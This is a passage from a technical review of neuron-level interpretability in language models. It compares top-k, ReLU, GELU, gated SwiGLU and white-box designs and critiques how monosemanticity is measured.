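In a Japanese version of the study, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) compared a top-k model whose residual stream had 3,072 entries with an ordinary model whose stream had 1,024. At 24 layers, the top-k model had a perplexity of about 9.5, against 11.8 for the ordinary model (converting from the logarithms they appear to report). Its average over six benchmarks was only about one point lower, but its ARC-Easy accuracy was 47% rather than 57%, so models matched on loss alone can evidently still differ greatly in what they can do.

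Sparsity explains only part of the increase in perplexity when top-k is applied to the residual stream. In an eight-layer model with a 1,024-entry residual stream, perplexity was 14.67 without top-k, 15.81 when top-k kept half of the entries (k = 512), and 18.75 with k = 8. The residual stream carries information from every earlier layer, so zeroing an entry can erase information that a later layer uses. Top-k in an MLP layer removes only part of that layer's contribution and leaves the rest of the stream intact.

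With eight layers and k = 64, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 entries lowered perplexity from 16.13 to 10.16, but perplexity was 10.28 at 8,192 entries. The Sparse Transformer's formula has no limit on the benefit of extra width, so it probably doesn't describe top-k on the residual stream.

### What the entropy measures show

Takahashi and colleagues measured how selective each coordinate is in two ways. The first, token entropy, uses a coordinate's average activation on each token in the vocabulary. Dividing these averages by their sum gives shares p_d, and the entropy is

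H = −Σ_d p_d log p_d

Entropy is zero if a coordinate responds to only one token and reaches its maximum if the coordinate responds equally to all 32,000. It was about 6 to 7 in the 24-layer top-k models, compared with 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers of the ordinary models. If the logarithm is natural, an entropy of 6.5 corresponds to responding equally to about 670 tokens, and 9.4 to about 12,000. Entropy rose sharply in the last two layers of the top-k models, where the constraint no longer applied.

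Removing weak activations lowers token entropy even if each feature is still represented by the same coordinates. Suppose a coordinate has an average activation of 10 on one token and 1 on each of nine others, which gives an entropy of 1.73. If top-k zeroes the nine weaker responses, the entropy falls to 0, even though the coordinate's input weights haven't changed. Applying top-k to an ordinary model after training would show how much of the drop in entropy comes from this effect.

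Semantic entropy is supposed to measure whether the tokens that strongly activate a coordinate have related meanings. Takahashi and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of these tokens, sorted the similarities into 1,000 bins, and took the entropy of the resulting distribution. The entropy was 3.0 to 3.7 in the top-k models and 4.3 to 4.4 in the ordinary ones.

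This formula measures how much the similarities vary, not how high they are. If a coordinate responded to ten equally unrelated tokens, every pair of different tokens would fall into the same bin. Even if the calculation also compared each token with itself, the entropy would be at most 1 bit, which is lower than the top-k models' average. Low entropy therefore doesn't show that a coordinate represents one concept.

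The ordinary model is also a weak baseline for both measures, because nothing in its architecture encourages residual stream coordinates to represent single features. The results are reasonable evidence that top-k gives these coordinates more distinct roles than they normally have, but not that the coordinates are easier to interpret than an ordinary model's MLP neurons or a sparse autoencoder's units.

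### Steering and tracing single coordinates

Takahashi and colleagues ran a more causal test by changing coordinates and observing what the model wrote. They chose coordinates with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand, and added between 5 and 30 to their pre-activations at every token. With the prompt "Once upon a time", raising a coordinate labelled "number" produced a string of number words, and raising one labelled "science" produced a story about scientists.

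Raising the coordinate for "work" produced a repetitive passage about a power plant and an engine. The coordinate clearly affects the output, but the label may be too simple, since an engine does work in a different sense from an employee. The examples were hand-picked, and the experiment didn't include a comparison with coordinates in an ordinary model. Strong steering may reveal only what a coordinate does at high values, so it can't rule out that the coordinate represents a second feature at lower values.

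One practical advantage of this design is that coordinates keep their positions across layers and throughout training. Sparse autoencoders trained on different layers or stages of training may learn different lists of features, so researchers have to match the features across lists. Takahashi and colleagues could follow coordinate 894 directly. During the first 1,000 training steps, it responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, and later in nearly all layers. Residual connections make this possible by adding each layer's output to the same coordinates.

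### Selecting linear neurons

Some designs use top-k mainly to save computation, since a processor can skip neurons whose output is zero. *Spark Transformer* (2025) applies top-k to MLP pre-activations before GELU for this reason. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) also aims for efficiency, using a layer called sgatlin (sparsely gated linear neurons), and includes a small interpretability study.

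In sgatlin, a gating network selects k = 8 neurons in each of several parallel channels. Within a channel, the output is

Σ_i g_i · w_i^out · (w_i^in · z)

where z is the layer's input, g_i is a neuron's gating score, and the sum covers only the selected neurons. Neither the gating scores nor the neurons pass through ReLU, GELU or Swish. The layer as a whole is still nonlinear, because different inputs select different neurons and because g_i itself depends on z.

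Scoring every neuron would take a lot of computation, so the gating network arranges the neurons in a grid. With a million neurons, it computes 1,000 scores for the rows and 1,000 for the columns, then finds the best row and column combinations without checking each one. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1% of the layer's parameters were active on any token. Schug found that models with sgatlin layers predicted text better than models with ordinary MLP or SwiGLU layers when all were trained with the same number of arithmetic operations. The comparison doesn't measure training time, and current hardware runs dense layers more efficiently.

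Adding a conventional activation function to sgatlin raised its perplexity. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 18.19 to 21.09 with ReLU, 20.84 with GELU and 20.64 with Swish. The selection alone appears to provide enough nonlinearity. This weakens the assumption that a sparse layer needs ReLU, though perplexity measures only how well the models predict text.

Linear neurons could be harder to interpret because their values can be negative as well as positive. If a selected neuron's gating score stays the same, changing w_i^in · z from 3 to −3 reverses the direction in which it pushes the output. The neuron could therefore represent German text with positive values and recipes with negative ones. ReLU would set the negative values to zero.

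Schug compared the gating scores of whole groups of selected neurons in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, but didn't test whether individual neurons were monosemantic. Similar groups often handled related words. For example, the closest matches to the group for "dog" included groups for other animals, and names clustered near pronouns. Some words had no close match, and their nearest neighbours seemed unrelated.

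Schug also tested whether the groups store simple facts, such as a turtle being slow. Replacing the gating scores for one noun with those for another shifted the prediction only moderately towards the second noun's adjective. Replacing the scores at the noun had a larger effect than replacing them at the last word before the prediction, so the model seems to retrieve the fact as soon as the noun appears.

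These experiments interpret groups of neurons rather than individual neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* similarly proposes interpreting whole experts in mixture-of-experts models, because each expert receives related inputs. A group can have a specific meaning even if none of its neurons does, for example when eight polysemantic neurons have only one meaning in common.

### Other kinds of competition

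Ferrao and colleagues' model uses top-k only during training. The model runs both with and without the neurons that top-k excludes, and training minimizes the sum of the two losses. Researchers then discard the gating networks, which conveniently leaves an ordinary transformer, but any neuron can then activate.

Ferrao and colleagues tested top-k activations in eight-layer models with about three million parameters, trained on TinyStories. They examined one model, with k = 2, neuron by neuron. Its automated interpretability score was 0.46, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary model, but its perplexity was 6.66, compared with 5.73. Without a loss-matched baseline, it is hard to tell whether competition between neurons or weaker performance caused the small gain in interpretability, especially since Oskin's badly trained GELU models also had unusually readable neurons.

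They described the result as more interpretability with less sparsity. However, they measured sparsity by the size of the weights, which doesn't show how many neurons were active, so the result doesn't conflict with the idea that sparse activations help.

*Training for Interpretability*, a blog post by hisku, describes a 30-million-parameter model that kept only the top 10% of neurons in each layer. Based on the examples that activated each neuron most strongly, hisku rated nine of 20 neurons monosemantic, compared with five of 20 in an ordinary model. That difference is only 1.4 standard errors, and about 35% of the top-k model's neurons never fired. A more useful finding was that penalizing correlations between neurons reduced those correlations by about 40%, but measured polysemanticity rose by about 15%. This is possible because two neurons can be uncorrelated even when each responds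 to several unrelated things.

Vision researchers have also revived local winner-take-all. In DISCOVER (2023), Panousis and Chatzis trained image classifiers in which linear units compete within small blocks. The network picks the winner of each block at random, favouring units with larger values. As few as about 4% of a layer's neurons were active on an image. Panousis and Chatzis then used a model trained on both images and text to generate descriptions of the neurons. High sparsity leaves fewer neurons to inspect for each decision. However, an automatic description isn't evidence that a neuron is monosemantic, because such methods can also produce a plausible description of a neuron with several meanings.

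### The limits of small models and automated scores

The strongest result, from the Sparse Transformer, comes from stories written with a vocabulary suitable for young children. A layer with 8,192 neurons may have room for most of the features that matter in such stories. Text about law, medicine and programming in many languages contains far more features. If they outnumber the neurons, the cross-entropy argument from the previous section applies, and training may favour neurons that combine several features. The fitted formula can't predict when this would happen, because it describes loss and not readability.

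Korznikov and colleagues also measured neuron scores for only one of their 28 top-k models. They showed that k = 8 with 8,192 neurons works well, but not how the neuron score changes with k. The score could improve steadily as k falls, or most of the benefit could already appear at k = 64, where a model would need less than half the width to reach the same loss. They released all the models, so other researchers could measure this without training new ones.

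Takahashi and colleagues trained on broader text and reached about one billion parameters, but they changed the residual stream and didn't score MLP neurons, so their results can't show whether the Sparse Transformer's advantage holds at that size. A convincing test would require training MLP top-k models on varied text, matching them with ordinary models on both loss and benchmark accuracy, and using several random seeds.

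Such a test should also sample each neuron's activations evenly from weakest to strongest and include passages that don't activate the neuron but closely resemble those that do. Blinded human raters could then check a subset of the automated scores, especially for neurons with abstract meanings. Weak activations are easier to study with top-k than with SoLU, because each neuron has far fewer nonzero activations and no later LayerNorm can restore the ones top-k removed.

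## Neurons in ReLU and GELU language models

Most language models use an activation function chosen for reasons other than interpretability, so studies of these models show what neurons are like by default. Researchers have found many polysemantic neurons in both ReLU and GELU models, along with some that seem to have a single meaning. Very few experiments change only the activation function, so it is hard to tell how much the choice between ReLU and GELU matters.

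### Sparse probing of GELU models

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues let each probe use at most k neurons, so a probe with k = 1 finds the neuron that best matches a feature. They probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, which use GELU and have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

In early layers, they looked for neurons that detect compound terms such as "social security", which means something different from its two words taken separately. For each of 21 terms, they found many neurons that almost perfectly separated the term from phrases containing only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

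The model can still identify the term by combining neurons. If three neurons each output 1 for a thousand phrases and 0 otherwise, and "social security" is the only phrase that activates all three, their sum is 3 for that phrase and at most 2 for any other. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons whose sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed. They believe this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

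They also argue that superposition is much more common in the first quarter of the layers, because neurons there combine large input weights with large negative biases. Their idealized model of superposition predicts this combination. But the pattern is weak evidence on its own, since the monosemantic neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks also had negative biases.

Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to represent the context of a whole passage. One fired on French text, and another fired on the word "return" only in Go code. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest, but barely affected the loss on other languages. This shows that the model uses the neuron mainly for French, though this test can't rule out that the neuron also represents a rare second feature.

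Another neuron had a misleadingly good probing score. It detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings. For example, if paper titles made up 0.1% of tokens and section headings 0.2%, and a neuron fired on both, a test set with 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 random other tokens would contain only about two heading tokens. The neuron's precision on that set would be 99.8%, but in ordinary text two thirds of its activations would be on headings.

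A combination of simpler features can be mistaken for a feature in superposition, because either may need several neurons. For example, a model could represent "athlete" through separate monosemantic neurons for each sport. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but some features needed more, perhaps because a larger model can replace one neuron for capitalized text with several for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

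### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons

Probing starts from a list of features and looks for neurons that match them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) started from the neurons instead in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, another GELU model, and gave each description an automated interpretability score. The vast majority scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of these not very interesting.

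Some of the 99% of neurons with low scores may not be polysemantic. A neuron might follow a single rule that is too complicated for a short description, or GPT-4 might miss a simple one. Human descriptions scored better than GPT-4's, so some of the failures came from the method. Scores also fell in later layers and larger models, where neurons may be more polysemantic or may represent more abstract ideas.

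Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that were easier to describe than neurons. They started from a random direction in a layer's activations, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated these steps. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that the resulting directions in one layer scored 0.718 on average, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147. This is good evidence that some directions are easier to describe than the neuron axes. But the search optimized the score, so the gap exaggerates how much better a typical feature direction would do.

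The most relevant result for this topic is OpenAI's report that training models with different activation functions improved the scores, but its announcement doesn't name the functions or give the size of the improvement. The credits in Bills and colleagues' paper mention a "sparse activation function" that Gabriel Goh suggested. Details of the function and its effect could not be found, so the result can't support any particular design.

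### Ratings of neurons in a one-layer ReLU model

ReLU avoids the small negative activations that complicate GELU neurons, but its neurons can still be hard to interpret. In the one-layer ReLU model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one of the 512 neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One of the researchers rated neurons from this model and features from a sparse autoencoder without knowing which were which. The scale went up to 14, and the examples covered the whole range of activation strengths. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

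These ratings seem much worse than those of ordinary GELU models in the SoLU experiment, where raters found about 35% of neurons interpretable. But the SoLU raters looked only at the strongest activations and used a different scale, so the two results can't show whether ReLU or GELU makes neurons more interpretable. The autoencoder also had an advantage over the neurons, because it could divide the layer's activity among 4,096 features instead of 512.

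### Dead neurons and token detectors in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found more specialized ReLU neurons in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They recorded only whether each neuron was active. This is easy with ReLU, where an inactive neuron outputs zero, but would require an arbitrary cutoff with GELU.

In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. These dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Many of the remaining neurons there detected single words. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if it met two conditions:

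- It fired at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens (usually variants of the same word) was present.
- Those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations.

This test is stricter than looking at the top examples, because a weak activation on an unrelated token counts as much as a strong one. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons passed, only about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million MLP neurons. A neuron that responds to a topic such as music would fail the test, however consistently it responded.

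More than 80% of the detectors also pushed the residual stream away from the token that activated them. A detector for "weather", for example, made "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next token and "weather" less likely. A neuron with a simple trigger can therefore have two effects on the output, and a description based only on its activations would miss them.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers can give words their own neurons because there are relatively few words, while later layers have to represent far more ideas than they have neurons. This agrees with the earlier argument about width and may also explain why larger OPT models had more token detectors, though those models also differ in depth and ability.

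### Sparse firing as a sign of interpretability

ReLU models can become very sparse without any special design. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) studied T5, a text-to-text ReLU model. Before training, about half of the neurons in each layer were active on a given token. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%.

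To find out why, Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which every label was random. Even then, fewer than 10% of neurons in each layer were active. Sparsity also appeared when the images were random. They suspect that the sparsity comes from the training process, and they showed in a simplified network that the first training steps tend to reduce activations.

The random-label experiment is strong evidence that sparse firing doesn't imply meaningful features. The network still received real images, so its neurons may have detected something in them, but learning human categories wouldn't have helped it predict the labels. Random images removed the structure in the input as well.

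Sparse firing isn't necessary for interpretability either. Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron fires on most tokens in a French passage. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT whose activation depended on a token's position rather than its content. In one layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons responded to different positions and together covered all positions in the text. Such neurons are easy to describe even if they fire on a large share of tokens.

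A low firing rate limits how many common features a neuron can represent. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens can't fully represent two separate features that each appear on 1% of tokens, but it can represent a hundred that each appear on 0.01%. A sparse neuron can therefore still be polysemantic by combining many rare features, which is the hardest kind of polysemanticity to notice.

### Why released models can't isolate the activation function

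Early layers of OPT, which uses ReLU, contain thousands of token detectors, while early layers of Pythia, which uses GELU, contain neurons that fire on many unrelated phrases. This difference may not be due to ReLU, because Voita and colleagues searched OPT for neurons that detect single tokens, while Gurnee and colleagues searched Pythia for neurons that detect compound terms. Either kind of neuron could exist in both models.

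The models also differ in training data, size and width. Pythia computes attention and MLP layers in parallel, so an MLP layer's input doesn't include the output of the attention layer in the same block. Normalization and training settings can differ too, and Jermyn and colleagues showed in toy networks that the learning rate alone can determine whether neurons become monosemantic.

Models that use ReLU can differ greatly in how many of their neurons are dead, meaning that they never fire on the text tested. Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in T5, even though they tested it on only about 410,000 tokens, while Voita and colleagues found that most neurons in some layers of OPT were dead on fifty times as much text. If ReLU doesn't determine whether neurons fire, comparing one ReLU model with one GELU model is weak evidence of how ReLU affects what neurons represent.

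### Experiments that change the activation function

Oskin's 2026 study, which trained 12-layer models of the same size on the same data, is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in language models. To score each neuron, it ranked tokens by the response predicted from the neuron's weights and by the neuron's actual average response. The table shows how well the top eight tokens in the two rankings agree, along with accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

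| Activation function | Agreement on top eight tokens | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 34–38% | 24.8–27.4% |
| Sigmoid | 67–71% | 24.3–27.4% |
| Softplus | 71–75% | 22.4–26.9% |
| ReLU | 76–80% | 20.8–21.9% |

ReLU neurons have the most readable weights, but the ReLU models are also the worst at prediction, with perplexity about 10% higher than that of the other models. Oskin's failed GELU runs also had unusually readable neurons, so some of ReLU's advantage in readability may come from the models' lower quality.

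A larger problem is that the score partly measures the activation function itself. GELU reaches its minimum at about −0.75 and rises again below that, so a pre-activation of −2 gives a higher activation (−0.05) than a pre-activation of −1 (−0.16). About 60% of the pre-activations in the trained GELU models were below −0.75. Oskin applied other functions to those pre-activations without retraining. In a version of the test that used the pre-activations directly, agreement rose from 67% with GELU to 96% with softplus and 99% with the sigmoid. The model had learned the same features in each case, so higher agreement doesn't mean neurons are more monosemantic.

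Oskin's measurements of circuits don't have this problem. In the GELU model, a typical prediction depended on 53 neurons and attention channels for 90% of its net support, compared with 32 to 36 in the ReLU, sigmoid and softplus models. Tracing the causes back through earlier layers raised the count to 736 for GELU and 99 to 182 for the others. But the models without GELU also passed the values in their attention layers through a sigmoid, so the smaller circuits may have come from that change.

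The comparison among the other three functions is more direct because their attention layers were the same. By Oskin's measure, ReLU neurons responded to two or three tokens on average, while sigmoid neurons responded to five to seven. This suggests that ReLU makes neurons more selective, with some loss in performance, but a neuron that responds to three unrelated words is still polysemantic.

Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, made a comparison with a known right answer by training networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data from 25 clusters. The correct output depended on a different input coordinate in each cluster, so a network had to identify the cluster and then use the right coordinate. They called a neuron specialized if its weights pointed almost entirely towards one cluster's coordinates. They called a specialized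 neuron monosemantic if that cluster produced more than half of its activation energy, which is the sum of its mean squared activations over the clusters.

| | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that mattered for the output | 3,879 | 431 |
| Share of these that were specialized | 16% | 78% |
| Share of specialized neurons that were monosemantic | 66% | 46% |
| Monosemantic neurons as a share of those that mattered | about 10% | about 36% |

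Neither function looks better on every measure. Specialized neurons were more likely to be monosemantic in the ReLU network, which had about 400 monosemantic neurons, compared with about 150 in the GELU network. But a randomly chosen important neuron was over three times as likely to be monosemantic in the GELU network. The 50% cutoff is lenient, because a neuron could pass with 49% of its energy coming from one other cluster.

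These results show that the activation function can change how a network divides a task among its neurons, even on the same data. They aren't enough to predict which function would do better in a language model, where there are far more features and they often occur together.

Squared ReLU, which squares ReLU's output, is worth testing in a similar way because, like SoLU, it weakens spread-out features more than concentrated ones. In *ReLU² Wins* (2024), models with 1.3 billion parameters and the same number of neurons per layer averaged 50.5% on eight benchmarks with squared ReLU and 48.9% with ordinary ReLU. Squared ReLU therefore seems to avoid ReLU's loss in accuracy, but the benchmarks don't measure whether its neurons are easier to interpret.

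### White-box models with a soft threshold

In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) changed more than the activation function. They adapted CRATE, a transformer-like design in which each layer carries out a step of a mathematical procedure for compressing data and making it sparse. CRATE's designers call it a white box because each step's purpose is known in advance.

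In place of an MLP layer, CRATE computes a sparse code for its input z with a set of templates D. It starts with all activations at zero and applies this update twice:

a ← ReLU(a − η Dᵀ(Da − z) − ηλ)

Here Da is the reconstruction of the input from the current activations, η is the step size and λ sets the threshold. The soft threshold subtracts ηλ from each value and replaces negative results with zero. The second update adds selective competition like that of the locally competitive algorithm.

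The earlier example of two templates with an overlap of 0.6 shows the effect. Suppose the input is exactly template 1, η is 1 and λ is 0.1. The first update gives activations of 0.9 for template 1 and 0.5 for template 2. The second gives 0.6 and 0, so the neuron for template 2 turns off. CRATE stops after these two updates to save computation.

Bai and Ma compared CRATE with GPT-2-style models of up to 12 layers that had the same number of neurons per layer relative to the size of the residual stream. On automated interpretability scores similar to those used for GPT-2's neurons, CRATE scored up to 103% higher.

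This result is promising, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the soft threshold. CRATE's attention layers use one matrix where GPT-2 uses three, and its sparse layer replaces the residual stream's value instead of adding to it. CRATE also predicted text worse than GPT-2, so the two models weren't matched on loss. Training CRATE with one update instead of two would be informative, because the first update is just a ReLU layer with a fixed threshold and no competition.

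### Whether monosemanticity helps or hurts performance

In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) propose that large models perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. Part of their evidence is that removing a neuron that responds to French does less damage in larger Pythia models. If monosemantic neurons did make models worse, designers would face a permanent trade-off between monosemanticity and performance.

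That evidence is weak. The largest Pythia model has about 44 times as many neurons as the smallest, so each neuron would probably matter less even if the share of monosemantic neurons stayed the same. The larger model may also have several neurons for different aspects of French.

Wang and colleagues then developed a training method that discourages monosemantic neurons, and reported good results on language, image and physics tasks. To find these neurons without a list of features, they used the score

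(z − mean)² / variance

where z is a neuron's current activation, and the mean and variance come from its earlier activations. For a neuron that is either off or on at a fixed strength, and on for a share p of inputs, the score when it fires is (1 − p)/p. A neuron that fires on 1% of tokens scores 99, whether they are all German or half German and half recipes. A perfectly monosemantic neuron for a feature on 2% of tokens scores only 49. The score therefore measures how unusual an activation is, not how many meanings the neuron has. The method may help by preventing a network from relying too much on rare, strong activations, which would say little about monosemanticity.

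In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. They found no consistent relationship between model size and a measure based on input weights and biases, and argued that comparisons between different models are unreliable. They therefore studied how single models changed during direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the answers people prefer. Monosemanticity rose by their measures, especially in earlier layers. Adding a training term to raise one of these measures further also helped the model learn the preferences better.

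That measure is one minus the cosine similarity between the activations for different inputs, and it has a serious flaw: it can give polysemantic neurons a perfect score. In the first section's two-neuron example, rotating the activations made both neurons polysemantic but kept the activations for German text and recipes at right angles, so their cosine similarity was zero before and after the rotation. Yan and colleagues have shown that more distinct activations can accompany better preference learning, but not that monosemantic neurons cause the improvement.

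*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the dispute as unsettled. Neither side measured monosemanticity well enough to resolve it, and the answer probably depends on how many neurons a model has. Korznikov and colleagues' top-k model matched an ordinary model's loss and scored much higher for readability, but only with eight times as many neurons per layer. If the number of neurons is fixed, the cross-entropy argument still implies that forcing each neuron to represent one feature will make a language model worse.

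## Neurons in gated language models such as those using SwiGLU

In the gated MLP layers of many recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two values, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. This makes it easy for a single neuron to have two meanings. Two 2026 studies nevertheless found that neurons in gated models are surprisingly good units for explaining what the models do. Neither compared gated models with ungated ones, so gating may not be the reason.

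### The product of two values

A ReLU or GELU neuron has one vector of input weights. A gated neuron has two, w_gate and w_in, which produce two pre-activations, x_gate and x_in. Under SwiGLU, the neuron's activation is

Swish(x_gate) · x_in

GEGLU uses GELU in place of Swish, and ReGLU uses ReLU. Llama and OLMo models use SwiGLU, while Gemma models use GEGLU (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). The table shows the four possible sign combinations and a bilinear neuron, which multiplies the two values.

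| x_gate | x_in | SwiGLU | GEGLU | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.52 | 3.91 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | −3.52 | −3.91 | −4 |
| −2 | 2 | −0.48 | −0.09 | −4 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.48 | 0.09 | 4 |

A positive x_gate opens the gate, and the activation has the same sign as x_in. A negative x_gate almost closes the gate. The activation then has the opposite sign to x_in and is at most 0.28 times its size, because Swish never falls below −0.28.

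These small values can still matter. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), clamping only the negative pre-activations of a small group of neurons damaged the model's grammar and predictions far more than doing the same to control neurons.

The sign of a gated neuron's activation is also partly a convention. Reversing the signs of both w_in and the output weights, w_out, flips the sign of each of the neuron's activations but leaves the layer's output unchanged. A researcher who looks only at a neuron's largest positive activations therefore sees an arbitrary half of its behaviour.

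### One meaning for each sign

Suppose w_gate is (1, 0) and w_in is (0, 1). German text adds (2, 2) to the residual stream, and a recipe adds (2, −2). The SwiGLU activations are 3.52 and −3.52, so the neuron adds a multiple of w_out for German text and subtracts the same multiple for a recipe. A German recipe gives (4, 0) and an activation of zero, because the two features cancel along w_in. The toy model that stored two features in one number, with weights of +1 and −1, had the same arrangement.

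When the gate is wide open, Swish(x_gate) is close to x_gate, and the activation is approximately

x_gate · x_in = ¼(x_gate + x_in)² − ¼(x_gate − x_in)²

Inputs along w_gate + w_in make the activation positive, and inputs along w_gate − w_in make it negative. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses this to split every gated neuron into two units, one for each sign, each with its own effective input direction. If w_gate and w_in have the same length, the two directions are at right angles, so the geometry does not require the two units to have related meanings.

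Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give examples in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has its largest positive activations on the English word "it" and its largest negative activations on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another activates negatively on plural subjects in English, such as "they", and positively, though less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to". An interpreter who ignored the sign would call both neurons polysemantic. Splitting each neuron by sign gives units that are easier to describe, but it doesn't help when one sign covers several meanings.

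### Comparing input and output weights

Gerstner and Schütze classified gated neurons by the cosine similarity of w_out with w_gate and with w_in. They treated two vectors as similar if their cosine similarity was above 0.5 and as opposite if it was below −0.5, but ignored the sign for w_gate.

| | w_out aligned with w_gate | w_out not aligned with w_gate |
|---|---|---|
| w_out similar to w_in | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
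| w_out opposite to w_in | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| w_out unrelated to w_in | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

For example, suppose w_in and w_out both represent "the next word is *review*", and w_gate represents "the next word is a verb". When the model predicts a verb, this conditional enrichment neuron strengthens any existing evidence for or against "review". If w_out were reversed, the neuron would be a conditional depletion neuron and would weaken that evidence.

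Gerstner and Schütze applied the scheme to 12 models and found that conditional enrichment was consistently the most common of the first five classes in early-middle layers, while the last layers tended towards depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons fell into one of these five classes, rising to about half in layers 7 to 11, and over 80% of them were conditional enrichment neurons. Earlier studies of GPT-2 and OPT, which have no gates, found that neurons that suppress what they detect were mostly in early layers. Gating might explain the difference, but the models also differ in age, size and training data.

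In most of the neurons, w_gate and w_in were nearly at right angles. Gerstner and Schütze found several such cases in which both vectors represented the same concept rather than two unrelated properties, which they call double checking. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1), so both can serve as partial tests for a concept in that direction. A neuron that uses them is strongly positive only in the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive, whereas a ReLU neuron without a bias fires in half of the plane.

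Double checking makes positive activations more selective, which should help with interpretation. However, neurons produce equally strong negative activations when x_gate is positive and x_in is negative. The evidence for double checking also comes from individual neurons that Gerstner and Schütze chose because they expected them to be interpretable, and most of these neurons are in the last few layers.

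Every neuron in a model can be classified by its weights, without running the model on any text. But the six classes describe how a neuron's input relates to its output, and a polysemantic neuron can belong to any of them.

### A neuron that promotes and suppresses "again"

Gerstner and Schütze built *GLUScope* to see what text produces each sign combination. They ran the model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded how often each combination occurred for each neuron. For a selection of neurons, the tool displays the 16 texts with the strongest activations in each combination.

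One neuron in the last layer has output weights that promote "again". Its x_gate was positive and its x_in negative on 67.7% of tokens, even though both input weight vectors point away from "again", which would suggest that the two values usually have the same sign. These opposite signs make the activation negative, so "again" becomes less likely. In the strongest examples, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron may stop the model from choosing "again" when one of these similar words is correct.

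Both values were negative on 17% of tokens, which makes the activation slightly positive. The strongest examples were often places where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once". In these cases the neuron strengthens a suitable prediction of "again" through the part of Swish that researchers usually treat as zero when interpreting neurons.

The other two combinations had no obvious pattern. When both values were positive, the two strongest activations were on "door" and on the end of "volcanoes". A tool that recorded only the largest positive activations would have shown these examples and missed the weaker ones where "again" was a plausible next word.

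### Circuits of neurons in Llama

Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons are needed to account for a particular behaviour, and whether fewer sparse autoencoder features would be enough. They did not examine whether each neuron has a single meaning.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences each for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. They scored a circuit in two ways:

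- Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average value. A perfect circuit scores 1.
- Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit itself is fixed at its average value. A perfect circuit scores 0.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and in these circuits a neuron counts separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features needed to be about the same size. Arora and colleagues found similar results in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

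Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse for two reasons. First, those studies used the output of the MLP layer, which comes after multiplication by the output weights and has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that multiplication, which are neurons in the strict sense, and found circuits about 100 times smaller.

The second reason was the method for estimating each neuron's importance. The usual method averages gradients over several altered versions of the activations, which is slow and noisy. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats the multiplying part of each nonlinearity as a constant, so Swish(x) = x·sigmoid(x) becomes x times a fixed number, and then multiplies each activation by its gradient.

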